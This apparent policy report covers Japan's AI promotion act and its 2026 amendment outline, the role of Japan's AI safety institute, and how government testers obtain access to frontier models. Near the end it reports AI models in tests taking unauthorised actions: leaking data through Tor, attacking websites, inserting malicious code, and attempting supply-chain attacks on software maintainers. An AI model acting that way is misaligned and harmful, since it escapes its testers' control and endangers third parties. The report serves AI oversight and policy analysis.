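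The headquarters drafts an AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopts. The plan binds ministries but creates no duties for companies. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and the second on 14 July 2026, and the government intends to revise it every year for the time being. Ministers can therefore change what they want from the institute without going back to parliament.

### What a company has to do

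One Asia Lawyers, a law firm, says in an August 2026 newsletter that only one of the act's 28 articles, Article 7, really addresses companies. It covers anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, and anyone else who uses AI in business. They should "endeavor" to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with measures national and local governments take under the act.

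The wording is stricter for companies than for universities, other research bodies and ordinary citizens, who need only "endeavor" to cooperate. According to the drafting paper, the difference reflects the importance of businesses in bringing AI from the laboratory into society. This reason concerns the spread of the technology, and the part of the paper on Article 7 does not mention inspections or safety tests.

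Article 16 gives the government something for companies to cooperate with. It tells the government to:

- collect information on trends in AI research, development and use, in Japan and abroad;
- analyse cases in which someone's wrongful or inappropriate use or development of AI has infringed people's rights and interests;
- consider measures in response, and carry out other studies;
- give companies, research bodies and others guidance, advice and information, or "take other necessary measures".

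The last phrase could hardly support an order to withdraw a model, even though it sounds broad. The government's own advisers pointed out that rules restricting people's rights need to be clear, and this one specifies neither an order nor the conditions for making one.

Articles 7 and 16 together suggest that a developer must cooperate if officials ask how it tested whether its model could help an amateur make a nerve agent. However, the act does not say which documents the developer must supply, how complete its answers must be or when they are due, and it does not mention access to models. If officials then asked to test a version without safeguards, the developer could say that it had already cooperated by answering their questions.

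The act also has few provisions for companies abroad. "Any person" in Article 7 presumably includes a foreign developer with customers in Japan, but the act does not require such a company to appoint a local representative, whereas Korea requires some foreign companies to do so.

Article 13 of the act requires the government to issue guidelines that follow international norms, and the headquarters adopted them on 19 December 2025. The economy and communications ministries also publish more detailed guidelines for businesses, last updated in March 2026. One Asia Lawyers warn companies not to assume that they need do nothing because the act has no penalties, since in practice these guidelines set the standard of conduct.

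### Why the act has no penalties

The Cabinet Office published the reasons in an interim report of 4 February 2025. The report came from the government's AI Strategy Council and a study group under it, which had heard from 15 researchers, companies and other witnesses, including Google, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary and Meta.

The experts accepted that penalties make a law easier to enforce because they give officials some means of compulsion. But they worried more that penalties could hold back the industry, and that defining exactly what to punish would take time in a field that changes quickly. Japanese companies also tend to obey the law so carefully that a new rule might make them give up research and products it did not prohibit.

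The experts also thought that much of the law was already in place. A table in their report matches each risk with existing statutes, such as defamation law for sexual deepfakes and the criminal code for computer viruses. They wanted new regulation only where companies' voluntary efforts could not be expected to deal with a problem.

The table lists no existing law for one risk, that people might lose control of an AI as capable as a human. By the experts' own method this was a gap, and voluntary efforts alone seem unlikely to fill it. The report leaves weapons and cyber-attacks to further study by the ministries responsible for security.

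The argument that Japanese companies already follow the rules is also weaker than it looks, because if they do, a penalty would rarely fall on them. It would mostly affect companies that are less careful, and according to the report, foreign companies provide much of the generative AI used in Japan. A narrow penalty for refusing to answer questions about the most powerful models would have affected almost no Japanese businesses.

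Such restraint was not needed to satisfy the public. The report cites an international survey in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation. Only 13% thought current rules were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share among the 17 countries surveyed.

Officials seem to have settled on the form of the law before the study group first discussed a draft of its report on 26 December 2024. A paper the Cabinet Office wrote for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau that November already outlines a bill with principles, basic measures, a strategy and a headquarters, but no chapter on penalties. The group had been meeting since August, so its discussions may have influenced the outline, but the report may also have justified a choice officials had already made.

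### Reputation in place of fines

Government inquiries would depend on companies' cooperation, and the experts did not expect companies to cooperate out of goodwill alone, so they wanted a legal basis for requesting it. They argued that a statutory duty has some effect by itself, on foreign companies as well as Japanese ones.

They also hoped that customers would put pressure on developers. The government would gather information about the safety of widely used models and, while protecting trade secrets, publish what people needed to know so that they could choose safer products. Independent certificates might also help them choose, and guidelines for government purchasing would give companies that wanted public contracts a reason to improve. A developer that cooperated could expect a better reputation and easier access to the Japanese market.

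This could plausibly work in Japan, where, according to Ichikawa, most firms already follow official guidelines. KeAi's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* summarises an October 2026 review by Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama, which traces this habit to "administrative guidance", a tradition in which agencies steer companies through recommendations. It also mentions companies' concern for their reputation and the close ties between ministries and organised business.

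Wang and Yokoyama also warn that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare events with very serious effects. One reason is that customers are supposed to reward safety, but most of the risk falls on other people. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails will notice if it leaks her messages, but she has little reason to pay more for a model that is worse at helping strangers design weapons.

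Publicity is also weak when a developer refuses to answer, because officials may have nothing to report except the refusal. The act doesn't expressly provide for naming a company that refuses, but Article 16 might allow it, because it lets the government provide information to businesses and other people. How much being named would hurt the company depends on how much it needs Japanese customers and public contracts.

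### An institute outside the act

Neither Japan's institute nor its host, IPA, appears in the act. The closest legal connection is Article 25, which lets the headquarters ask a class of public agencies that includes IPA for documents and opinions. Article 16 makes "the national government" responsible for collecting information, and the first Basic Plan puts the Cabinet Office in charge of this. The institute can help, but it has no power of its own to question a developer.

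Korea's act lists tasks for Korea's institute, although it lets the minister choose not to run one. Japan's institute has no statutory tasks, and Japan's act would not prevent ministers from closing it. But ministers also did not need to amend the act to decide in December 2025 that the institute should double in size.

Control of the institute is divided between the economy ministry, which oversees the institute's parent body, IPA, and the Cabinet Office, which runs AI policy and does the staff work for the headquarters. The first Basic Plan gave the Cabinet Office the lead in strengthening the institute, together with the economy ministry and others. The government is now considering making the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for the institute's work.

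The institute has more influence than its legal position suggests, largely through its director, Akiko Murakami. She was deputy chair of the study group behind the interim report, and she sits on the expert panel that advises on the Basic Plan. According to minutes published by the Cabinet Office, she told the panel on 9 April 2026 that the institute was a "1.5 line". The term adapts a model from corporate risk management, in which the first line runs the business, the second checks the risks and the third audits both. The institute would stand between the first two and bring companies together with the ministries that supervise them.

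The institute's job is different from policing developers. A company may speak more openly to a body that cannot punish it, but the institute will depend on that company's goodwill whenever it wants access to a model.

### Guides first, tests later

The institute has so far worked mainly for companies that want to use AI safely. An April 2026 Cabinet Office paper on revising the Basic Plan records a working group comment that the institute had spent most of its effort over two years on companies' worries about AI. It had given technical support for the government's business guidelines and published a series of its own guides.

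The paper divides the institute's future work into four activities. The first is to make "yardsticks" for AI, including guidelines for agents and for AI that controls robots, and benchmarks for industries such as health care, finance and education. The institute would also help develop international standards and a system in which independent bodies certify AI products.

The second is to be able to test models itself. The institute plans to build a full test environment with IPA, the communications research institute NICT and other partners, where it can check whether people could use a new AI to cause serious harm. Testing would begin with language models and later extend to agents and robots. The other two activities are collecting information on accidents and misuse, and working with institutes abroad.

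The testing plan includes new products from companies that have signed a memorandum of cooperation with the institute. The paper does not name these companies or specify whether "new" means before release, or whether a company would supply a version without safeguards. The memoranda therefore give the institute a way to reach models it otherwise could not, but only as long as the companies agree.

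The paper also mentions using the institute's evaluations to help prevent risky products from spreading. The institute would supply technical information to those responsible for acting on it. If the institute found a dangerous model, the government could advise the developer under Article 16 but would need another law to take the model off the market.

Members of the working group disagreed about how much to ask of the institute. Some hoped it would calm the public's fears about AI. Others doubted that it had enough staff. One warned against promising reassurance and said the government should describe the risks accurately and let users decide. That is sensible advice for someone choosing a translation tool, but it does not help with a model that could endanger people who never chose to use it.

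### Plans for a larger institute

On 19 December 2025, a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published an urgent proposal to strengthen the institute. The committee wanted developers around the world to commission the institute to evaluate their frontier models before announcing or releasing them. The institute would rely on other public agencies and private firms at first, and later do the work itself. The committee also wanted to improve the institute's ability to deal with cyber-attacks by AI and with AI used for defence.

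Under the proposal, the government would raise staff from 30 to 60, using money from that year's supplementary budget. Every ministry would send people to the institute, and ministries with digital responsibilities would send several. The institute could also pay experts more than civil servants earn, which matters because AI companies can offer far higher salaries.

Four days later, the cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan, which included the doubling of staff and used the British institute's size as its benchmark. The Cabinet Office paper that quotes the plan's passages on the institute does not include the idea that developers would commission tests before release.

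| | Party proposal, 19 December 2025 | First Basic Plan, 23 December 2025 | Cabinet Office paper, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | From 30 to 60 | About double, at once | Posts that help researchers' careers |
| Tests | Developers commission them before release | Technical evaluation of AI models | New products of companies with memoranda |
| Oversight | Cabinet Office shares it | Cabinet Office leads the expansion | Government considers sharing it |
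| Money | Regular grants from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry | No amount given | Government looks for stable funding |

The word "commission" means that the developer would decide whether to have a test. A company might want one to reassure Japanese customers, or because the institute knows the language and culture better than the company's own staff. But it could also choose another evaluator, or none. The proposal does not say who would pay, or whether the institute could publish a result the client disliked. It also does not suggest a law requiring such tests, so even if the government adopted the proposal in full, the institute would still need the developer's consent.

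More staff would help in any case, because a body of 30 people that writes guidelines, works on standards and attends international meetings has few left to run long tests of agents. Even with 60 people, the institute would be much smaller than the British one it is modelled on, which has 200 technical evaluators. Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, told the expert panel in April that the government was already strengthening the institute's functions and staff, but she gave no number.

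### Article 16 in practice

Articles 7 and 16 have applied since 4 June 2025, three months before the headquarters existed. The first Basic Plan called for Article 16 studies of deepfakes and other misuse, and of AI's effects on people's lives. The April 2026 paper gives the institute a supporting role in such inquiries and lists deepfakes, intellectual property infringement, and discrimination in schools and hiring as subjects.

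These subjects fit the article, which directs the government to analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. A model that could help with a cyber-attack but has not yet harmed anyone fits less well. The interim report had recommended that the government also look into cases where a serious problem was likely. Officials could still ask about such a model under the article's more general wording on collecting information and conducting studies.

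At the panel's April meeting, members described the power in Article 16 differently. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor, said it was a framework for collecting information voluntarily, and that the government needed to make its guidance and advice more effective as society came to depend on AI. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer, called it an investigative power and wanted the government to use it quickly against serious infringements of rights. Ikegai's description is closer to the text, because the government cannot compel anyone to answer.

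Neither the minutes nor the April paper names a company that officials questioned under Article 16 or reports the findings of any inquiry. Ten months after the article took effect, the panel was still discussing how to make it work. One Asia Lawyers report that the second Basic Plan, adopted in July 2026, calls for an "active and constant review" of Japan's AI rules, including the act.

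## Why is Japan rewriting its law after one year?

Japan's government wants to amend its AI act because some companies did not cooperate with official inquiries, and because the newest AI models might help people carry out serious attacks. On 27 November 2026, less than fifteen months after the act came into full force, a government panel presented an outline of the amendment. Providers of the most capable AI would have to take safety measures, report serious incidents and answer officials' questions, and the government could penalise those that refused.

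### Companies that did not cooperate

Article 16 lets the government study AI and advise companies. In a draft for a working group on 18 November, the Cabinet Office wrote that some businesses had not cooperated with government inquiries under this article. According to 日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site that quotes the draft at length, officials did not identify the companies or the inquiries.

The admission shows that officials had used Article 16, which their April papers left unclear. But nobody outside the government can tell how many companies refused, whether they ignored the questions or answered only some of them, or whether they had a good reason, such as a trade secret. Officials also had a motive to mention the refusals, because they were arguing for penalties.

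Even a few refusals cast some doubt on the reasoning behind the 2025 act. The government's advisers had expected the duty to cooperate to have some effect without a penalty, helped by publicity. When the cabinet sent the bill to parliament in February 2025, Jiji Press reported that the government would be able to publish the names of malicious businesses. But the Cabinet Office's draft did not name the companies that had not cooperated, so their customers could not react.

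The companies may have refused to answer questions about deepfakes rather than weapons or cyber-attacks, since the first Basic Plan had called for Article 16 studies of deepfakes and other misuse. The amendment would make answers compulsory only for high-performance AI and a few very serious dangers. If the refusals concerned deepfakes, the government would still depend on Article 16 for such inquiries, and the same companies could refuse again.

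### From deepfakes to cyber-attacks

Deepfakes were one reason politicians first asked for penalties. In April 2026, a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party prepared a proposal asking the government to consider penalties for companies that ignore a request for a report. Asia Today, citing the Yomiuri newspaper, reports that the subcommittee also worried about foreign AI services that produce images resembling Japanese anime and manga characters. It wanted the companies to explain what data they had trained on and how they prevented such images. It also noted that the EU penalises companies for withholding information, and feared that Japan would find it harder than other governments to get answers.

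The same month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that proved very good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. In its draft of the second Basic Plan, dated 19 June, the government warned of a growing danger of cyber-attacks that use AI. Jiji Press reported that officials had Claude Mythos in mind.

By the autumn, the discussion was mostly about the more serious dangers. In the paper that set up the working group, officials described a growing fear that high-performance AI could seriously endanger people's lives through misuse or unexpected behavior. In 2025, the government's advisers had found no existing law on loss of control of AI. Addressing that threat is now one purpose of the amendment, according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese site IT Home.

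The act allowed for an early rewrite through a review clause that sets no date. The clause, which the Cabinet Office included in its summary of the law, requires the government to examine how the act is working as international and social conditions change, and to take measures if necessary.

### A month of meetings

On 26 October, the expert panel that advises on the Basic Plan heard how a new working group would review the legal framework. According to 日本時事新聞, the group has seven members: three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. George Shishido of the University of Tokyo chairs it. The members include Naoto Ikegai and Atsushi Okada, who gave very different descriptions of Article 16 in April.

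The group first met on 28 October. Akihisa Shiozaki, a vice-minister at the Cabinet Office, told members that the problem was no longer a simple choice between stricter and looser regulation. The minutes record members' opinions without names. One opinion was that voluntary information gathering works in some areas but not others, and that the law might now have to require certain disclosures. Another was that officials may not be able to ask for a report under Article 16 when harm is only likely. Someone also pointed out that industry-specific laws mostly govern the use of AI, so no rules cover a model while its developer is building and experimenting with it.

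Members were also wary of regulating too much. They warned against using the AI act to address every risk, since data protection law and industry laws already deal with many of them. A company that cannot tell whether a law covers it may hold back from useful work, even if it turns out to be exempt. And if Japan could not enforce its rules abroad, the burden would fall mostly on Japanese companies. But members also raised the possibility of emergency orders, and of penalties without a prior order where people's safety is at stake.

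On 9 November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told a French government conference on AI security that Japan would review the AI act and related rules. Two days later, officials showed the working group a first draft. It divided AI into systems above and below a certain level of performance, and risks into a few specific ones and the rest. Officials saw a strong need for binding law in only one of the four combinations, the specific risks of high-performance AI. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other three. Officials also wanted to deal with providers before users, because criminal law and industry laws already cover much of what users do.

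The third meeting, on 18 November, was held in writing, with officials sending the members a fuller draft. The government's AI strategy panel presented the outline on 27 November, a month after the working group first met.

| | Draft of 11 November | Draft of 18 November | Outline of 27 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duty | For high-performance AI, on specific risks | Names cyber-attacks, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and unexpected behaviour | Adds that providers must block dangerous answers |
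| Reports | Companies report to the government | After serious harm, and whenever officials demand one | Also when there is a concrete risk of serious harm |
| Penalty | For disobeying an order | For ignoring official demands, not for unsafe conduct itself | The same, at a level in line with other digital laws |
| Inspection | Not on the list | Not on the list | The government will consider whether it needs the power |
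| Japan's institute | A topic for discussion | A wider role, set out in law | Could carry out technical investigations |

### Whom the law would cover

The outline combines two tests for an AI service, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site that draws on Japanese press reports and the website Startup Fortune. The service must be powerful enough to cause widespread harm, and it must have enough users in Japan to pose a risk there.

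Training compute is one possible measure for the first test, but the outline sets no threshold. This partly revives an idea that the government's advisers doubted in 2025. At the October meeting, members heard that California and other American states use 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. One comment was that the government must also measure capability, because models will need less and less computation. If it did, somebody would have to test models to find out whether the law applied to them, and Japan's institute would be an obvious choice. Under the November draft, specialised products whose design keeps the risk low might also be exempt.

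The second test addresses the members' worry about clarity, because a company knows roughly how many Japanese customers it has. It also helps with enforcement, because a company that earns money in Japan has business there to lose. But the number of users is a poor measure of danger. An attacker in another country could use a model with no Japanese customers to shut down a hospital in Osaka. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to regulate this way. Nobody can count their users reliably, and members had pointed out in October that it may be impossible to find out who developed one.

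The revised law would automatically cover foreign providers whose services reach a certain level of use in Japan. The outline names no companies, but according to Jiji Press, the government apparently has OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Infobae cites a South Korean newspaper that adds Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The new duties would mostly not apply to businesses that build another company's AI into their own products. In the November draft, officials thought it reasonable for the original provider to take the safety measures, and were cautious about imposing the same duties on a firm that only uses the provider's AI. For example, a travel agency with a chatbot based on an American model would not have to check whether the model can help make nerve gas.

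### From the safety duty to a penalty

Providers covered by the law would first have to make their services safe. According to Infobae, this includes blocking answers that help with cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Providers of AI with strong hacking abilities might also have to check who their users are. The government would put the technical details in guidelines, which it can revise as models change without going to parliament. But companies would have to keep up with those revisions to know what the law requires.

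The provider would also have to tell the government when it discovered serious harm or a concrete risk of it. VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* reports that the duty extends to incidents in which the AI itself malfunctions. The outline leaves the deadline open but mentions two examples, the 15 days that California usually allows and the 72 hours in laws that New York and Illinois plan to apply in 2027.

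The government could also demand reports itself. This would close the gap that members had noticed in Article 16, because the November draft provides for quick information gathering when serious harm has happened or might happen. Shiozaki has said the whole package is meant to ensure that the state can get the information it needs in necessary or urgent cases.

Suppose a chatbot with several million Japanese users helps someone write a program that disables part of a railway's signalling. The provider discovers this and reports it. Officials ask how the provider tests the chatbot's safeguards. If the provider ignores the request, it can face a penalty. If it answers and the safeguards look weak, the government recommends better ones. The provider can decline if it has a valid reason. If it declines without one, the government can issue an order, and the provider faces a penalty for disobeying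 it.

The penalty is thus indirect. In the November draft, officials rejected direct penalties for what a company does or fails to do in developing and using AI. A careless company could therefore release a dangerous service, wait for a recommendation, follow it and pay nothing. This approach suits a government that mainly wants answers, and reduces the fear of punishment for an honest mistake. It is less suited to harm that happens quickly, since officials may still be writing a recommendation during an attack. Members had raised emergency orders for such cases, but the accounts of the outline do not mention them.

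It is less clear whether a provider would be penalized for hiding an incident. The November draft lists penalties for breaching the duty to report, which could include the duty to report an incident without being asked. Infobae's account of the later outline mentions penalties only for ignoring an order or a request for a report. If that account is complete, a company could hide an incident without penalty unless officials learned of it some other way, requested a report and were ignored.

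### A fine and an inspection that the outline does not settle

Many news reports give the maximum fine as 100 million yen, or about $627,000. The figure comes from the Nikkei, a Japanese business newspaper, and does not appear in the outline. According to Infobae, officials intend to use other Japanese digital laws as a guide in setting the maximum. The Nikkei may well have learned the government's plans, but the figure could change before there is a bill.

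The evidence for prison terms is even weaker. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, writes that individuals could go to prison for up to a year. Neither Jiji Press nor Infobae mentions this, and the working group's November draft specifies no type of penalty.

The Nikkei also reported that officials would be able to inspect the premises of companies with weak safeguards. Under the outline, however, the government would first consider whether it needs this power. If it created the power, it would limit its use and protect trade secrets. Inspections would matter most if a provider gave officials a misleading report. If the provider's staff and computers were abroad, though, inspectors in Tokyo might find little more than a sales office.

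### What the companies wanted

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and the American developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office published four of their submissions but withheld those of OpenAI and Sakana AI, so the public cannot compare OpenAI's requests with the draft that followed.

Anthropic asked for binding rules. It told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough, and supported government supervision of only the developers of the most advanced models. It was willing to accept legal duties to report serious incidents and to produce a risk report every six months. In return, it wanted one evaluation of a model and one report to count in every country. It also wanted Japan to give companies credit for the reports they already submit under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme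 the G7 began in 2023.

The idea of a single evaluation appeals to Japan because its institute has too few people to test every new model. If Japan accepted British results, its own testers could concentrate on what others neglect, such as whether safeguards also work in Japanese. But Japan would then have to trust another country's methods, and it would lose a reason to demand access for itself. Companies would also have an incentive to choose the least demanding evaluator, unless governments first agreed on a common standard.

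Google was more cautious, warning against a rigid approach and asking the government not to impose duties before a service is released. It wanted incident reporting to fit the existing rules for cyber incidents and to cover only cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. Under such a rule, a company might not have had to tell Japan about an attack like the one on Hugging Face, even though the same model could then have attacked a Japanese company. Google also argued that safety standards should apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its country or whether it publishes its model's weights.

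SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese language models, wanted the government to ask only for information it needed and to avoid excessive demands for trade secrets. It also worried that if the rules did not cover foreign competitors' services run from servers abroad, companies that took precautions in Japan would bear most of the burden.

The drafts took up many of these points. They cover foreign providers, as SB Intuitions had asked, and promise care with trade secrets. Officials also want to match other countries' rules and avoid duplicate paperwork. The law would be narrow and require incident reports, as Anthropic wanted, but the accounts of the outline mention neither the six-monthly risk reports it proposed nor any promise to accept a foreign evaluation. Google wanted no mandatory official tests before release, and the drafts include none, though providers would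 presumably need safeguards in place by launch. The outline defines incidents more broadly than Google wanted, including concrete risks as well as actual harm. The threshold for users in Japan also conflicts with Google's wish to cover providers of every size.

Members raised the problem of foreign providers on 28 October, two weeks before they heard from any of the companies, so this overlap does not prove that the companies wrote the law.

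### The institute's place in the law

The November draft added a wider role for Japan's institute to the list of matters the law should cover. This would be the institute's first legal mandate.

Officials have not defined the role, but Infobae reports that the institute could take charge of technical investigations. It might examine a provider's test results for the ministry that demanded them, or send experts on inspections if parliament allowed them. This would be quite different from its present work of writing guides for companies.

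The government also wants the institute to test more models. In June, Asia Today reported that the draft of the second Basic Plan put the institute in charge of evaluating AI for cybersecurity. It would get access to the newest models through closer ties with developers and foreign governments. Officials would use the results to press makers of IT products to fix weaknesses quickly.

Neither this plan nor the ruling party's earlier idea of developer-commissioned tests depends on a legal right to access a model, and the November draft does not list one. The draft lets the government demand reports. If an institute doubted a report, it would need the provider's consent to run its own test, or a government recommendation that the provider allow one. The government might be able to turn that recommendation into an order, but the provider could object that letting officials test a model is not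 a safety measure.

The draft also leaves it unclear how far the new duties would cover AI that is still being developed. They fall on those who provide AI as a service, although Kyodo describes them as applying to companies that develop and operate it. If they apply only to service providers, a model that a company was still testing would probably be outside the law. Development and experiments would then remain without rules, a gap that members noticed in October.

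### When a bill might come

The government plans to hold a public consultation on the outline and submit a bill to the ordinary session of parliament in 2027. VOV reports that the government will also seek agreement among the governing coalition parties. The South Korean broadcaster SBS, citing Mainichi, reports that officials had wanted to settle the reform's overall shape by the end of 2026.

By the start of December, the government still had to choose the measure of capability, the number of users, the deadline for incident reports and the size of the penalty. It also had to decide whether to create a power of inspection and how to make foreign providers pay the penalty. Accounts of the outline do not mention requiring providers to appoint a local representative, as Korea does for this purpose. Even if parliament passes the bill in the first half of 2027, companies will probably get some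 time to prepare, so for now the government has to keep relying on Article 16.

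## Do testers with a legal mandate get earlier or deeper access?

Testers with a legal mandate have not so far had earlier or deeper access. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which has no power over developers, tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra before their release. There is no public sign that the AI Office, Korea's institute or Japan's institute tested either model, before or after release. EU law would let the Commission examine a model more deeply than the UK institute apparently does, but only once the model is on the market. The Commission has not reported using that power.

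### From the public interface to the weights

At the lowest level of access, which researchers call black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Every customer of a developer has this access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, treats it as the least an auditor should have. Black-box access gives concrete evidence about the system, and the auditor can ask new questions instead of relying on the developer's records. It also avoids some risks of deeper access, such as the theft of a model's weights.

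When Casper, Ezell and colleagues wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), outside auditors mostly had only black-box access. The paper argues that a tester who can see inside a model can attack its safeguards more effectively, study how it produces its answers, and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. It also argues that auditors should see the developer's documentation, training data and internal test results. The two papers are compatible, since a minimum level of access can be necessary but still not enough.

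| What the tester can reach | What the tester can find out |
|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get from the model, and whether known tricks defeat its safeguards |
| Interface with safeguards switched off | What the model could do for someone who got round them |
| The model's hidden reasoning | Signs that it noticed the test, or planned something its answer leaves out |
| Permission to retrain the model | How easily someone could strip out its safeguards or add dangerous skills |
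| Weights and internal state | How the model arrives at an answer, and weaknesses that prompting alone would probably miss |
| Source code, training records and staff | How the developer built and tested the model, and which tests it skipped |

A tester also needs enough time and computing capacity. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The models it compared were still making progress as their token budgets grew. A tester with a tenth of that budget would have underestimated what an attacker could do with the same model.

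*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) applies this discussion to the general-purpose models that the EU regulates. Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site testing the best format but currently unfeasible, so they examine how to test remotely. Remote testing has to protect the developer's weights and keep the tester's questions secret, and the tester also needs proof that it is connected to the right model. The paper proposes a mix of technical and legal safeguards.

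Their paper came out more than a year before the Commission's implementing regulation. The regulation settles much of what the Commission may ask for, but not where the Office could safely examine a model's weights or internal state. In September 2026 the Commission was still building its own test environments.

### What the British institute received

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The British institute evaluated the model before the launch. At the start of June, the institute was the only body outside the United States known to have it, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, which draws on the Financial Times.

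Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack. In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in development. That version completed the attack in six of ten attempts, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It was also the first to complete a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute could therefore follow a model as it changed, and it saw a large improvement in about a month.

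The institute had similar results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the institute's hardest cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. A tester with access to several companies' models can compare them on equal terms, which no single developer can easily do.

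GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is the clearest example of deep access. UK AISI tested it before release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. UK AISI says that it can disable such filters because it is a "trusted testing partner", and that it also gives models access to the open internet, as a capable human attacker would have.

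Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation in which Astra tried to corrupt software by attacking the volunteers who maintain it. A tester with only the public version might never have seen this, because the classifiers could have stopped the model early on.

Even this access had limits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, screens its use with classifiers, and looks for abuse afterwards. Switching off the classifiers leaves the trained refusals in place, so the results could still understate what the model can do. None of the published accounts says that OpenAI or Anthropic gave the institute model weights. On paper, the Commission can demand more access than the British institute seems to receive.

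Deep access also brings risks. On 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, staff began reviewing the agent's actions. According to the Greek news site Reporter, the institute announced in August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during its tests, including attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code. So even a skilled public tester can lose control of a model, and the AI Office will face the same risk in its own test environments.

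The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2024 its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that cover testing before and after release. Mediafax reports that Anthropic worked with the US government to test Mythos and introduce it in sensitive departments, but does not name the centre. The US government had some models that no other government could get, but it is unclear how much of the testing the centre did.

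### How the British institute lost access, and regained it

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal right to access any model. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only and did not submit it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this gap in access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models, including Astra.

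On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them (summarised in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

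An American official defended the request by saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. If so, American agencies must have finished with Mythos Preview and Astra before the British institute received them. That is possible, but Bloomberg called the request a change of policy, and British officials evidently did not expect it.

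The White House soon reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report cited on 11 October in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. When reporters asked how secure the arrangement was, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

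### Who received the models in the EU, Korea and Japan

Several public bodies in the three jurisdictions received Mythos, mostly to use rather than examine. Under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. They learn a good deal about what it can do, but their role is not to measure its dangers or test its safeguards.

The European Commission began asking for access to Mythos soon after the April announcement, and in late May it sent officials to San Francisco. By then the White House had cited security concerns in rejecting Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic told the Commission it needed the American government's permission, and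 that the Commission also raised the matter with Washington.

Anthropic then offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than to the AI Office. The two sides spent months negotiating the type and extent of ENISA's access. According to Mediafax, they also discussed how much access Anthropic might gain to European systems while ENISA used the model.

In June the American government intervened again. The Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it was concerned that users could get past the safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some of the roughly 200 organisations with the older Mythos Preview kept it. She also writes that the order cut off ENISA, although other accounts suggest that ENISA was still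 negotiating and did not yet have access. The government later eased the restrictions but left it unclear which foreign institutions could have Mythos.

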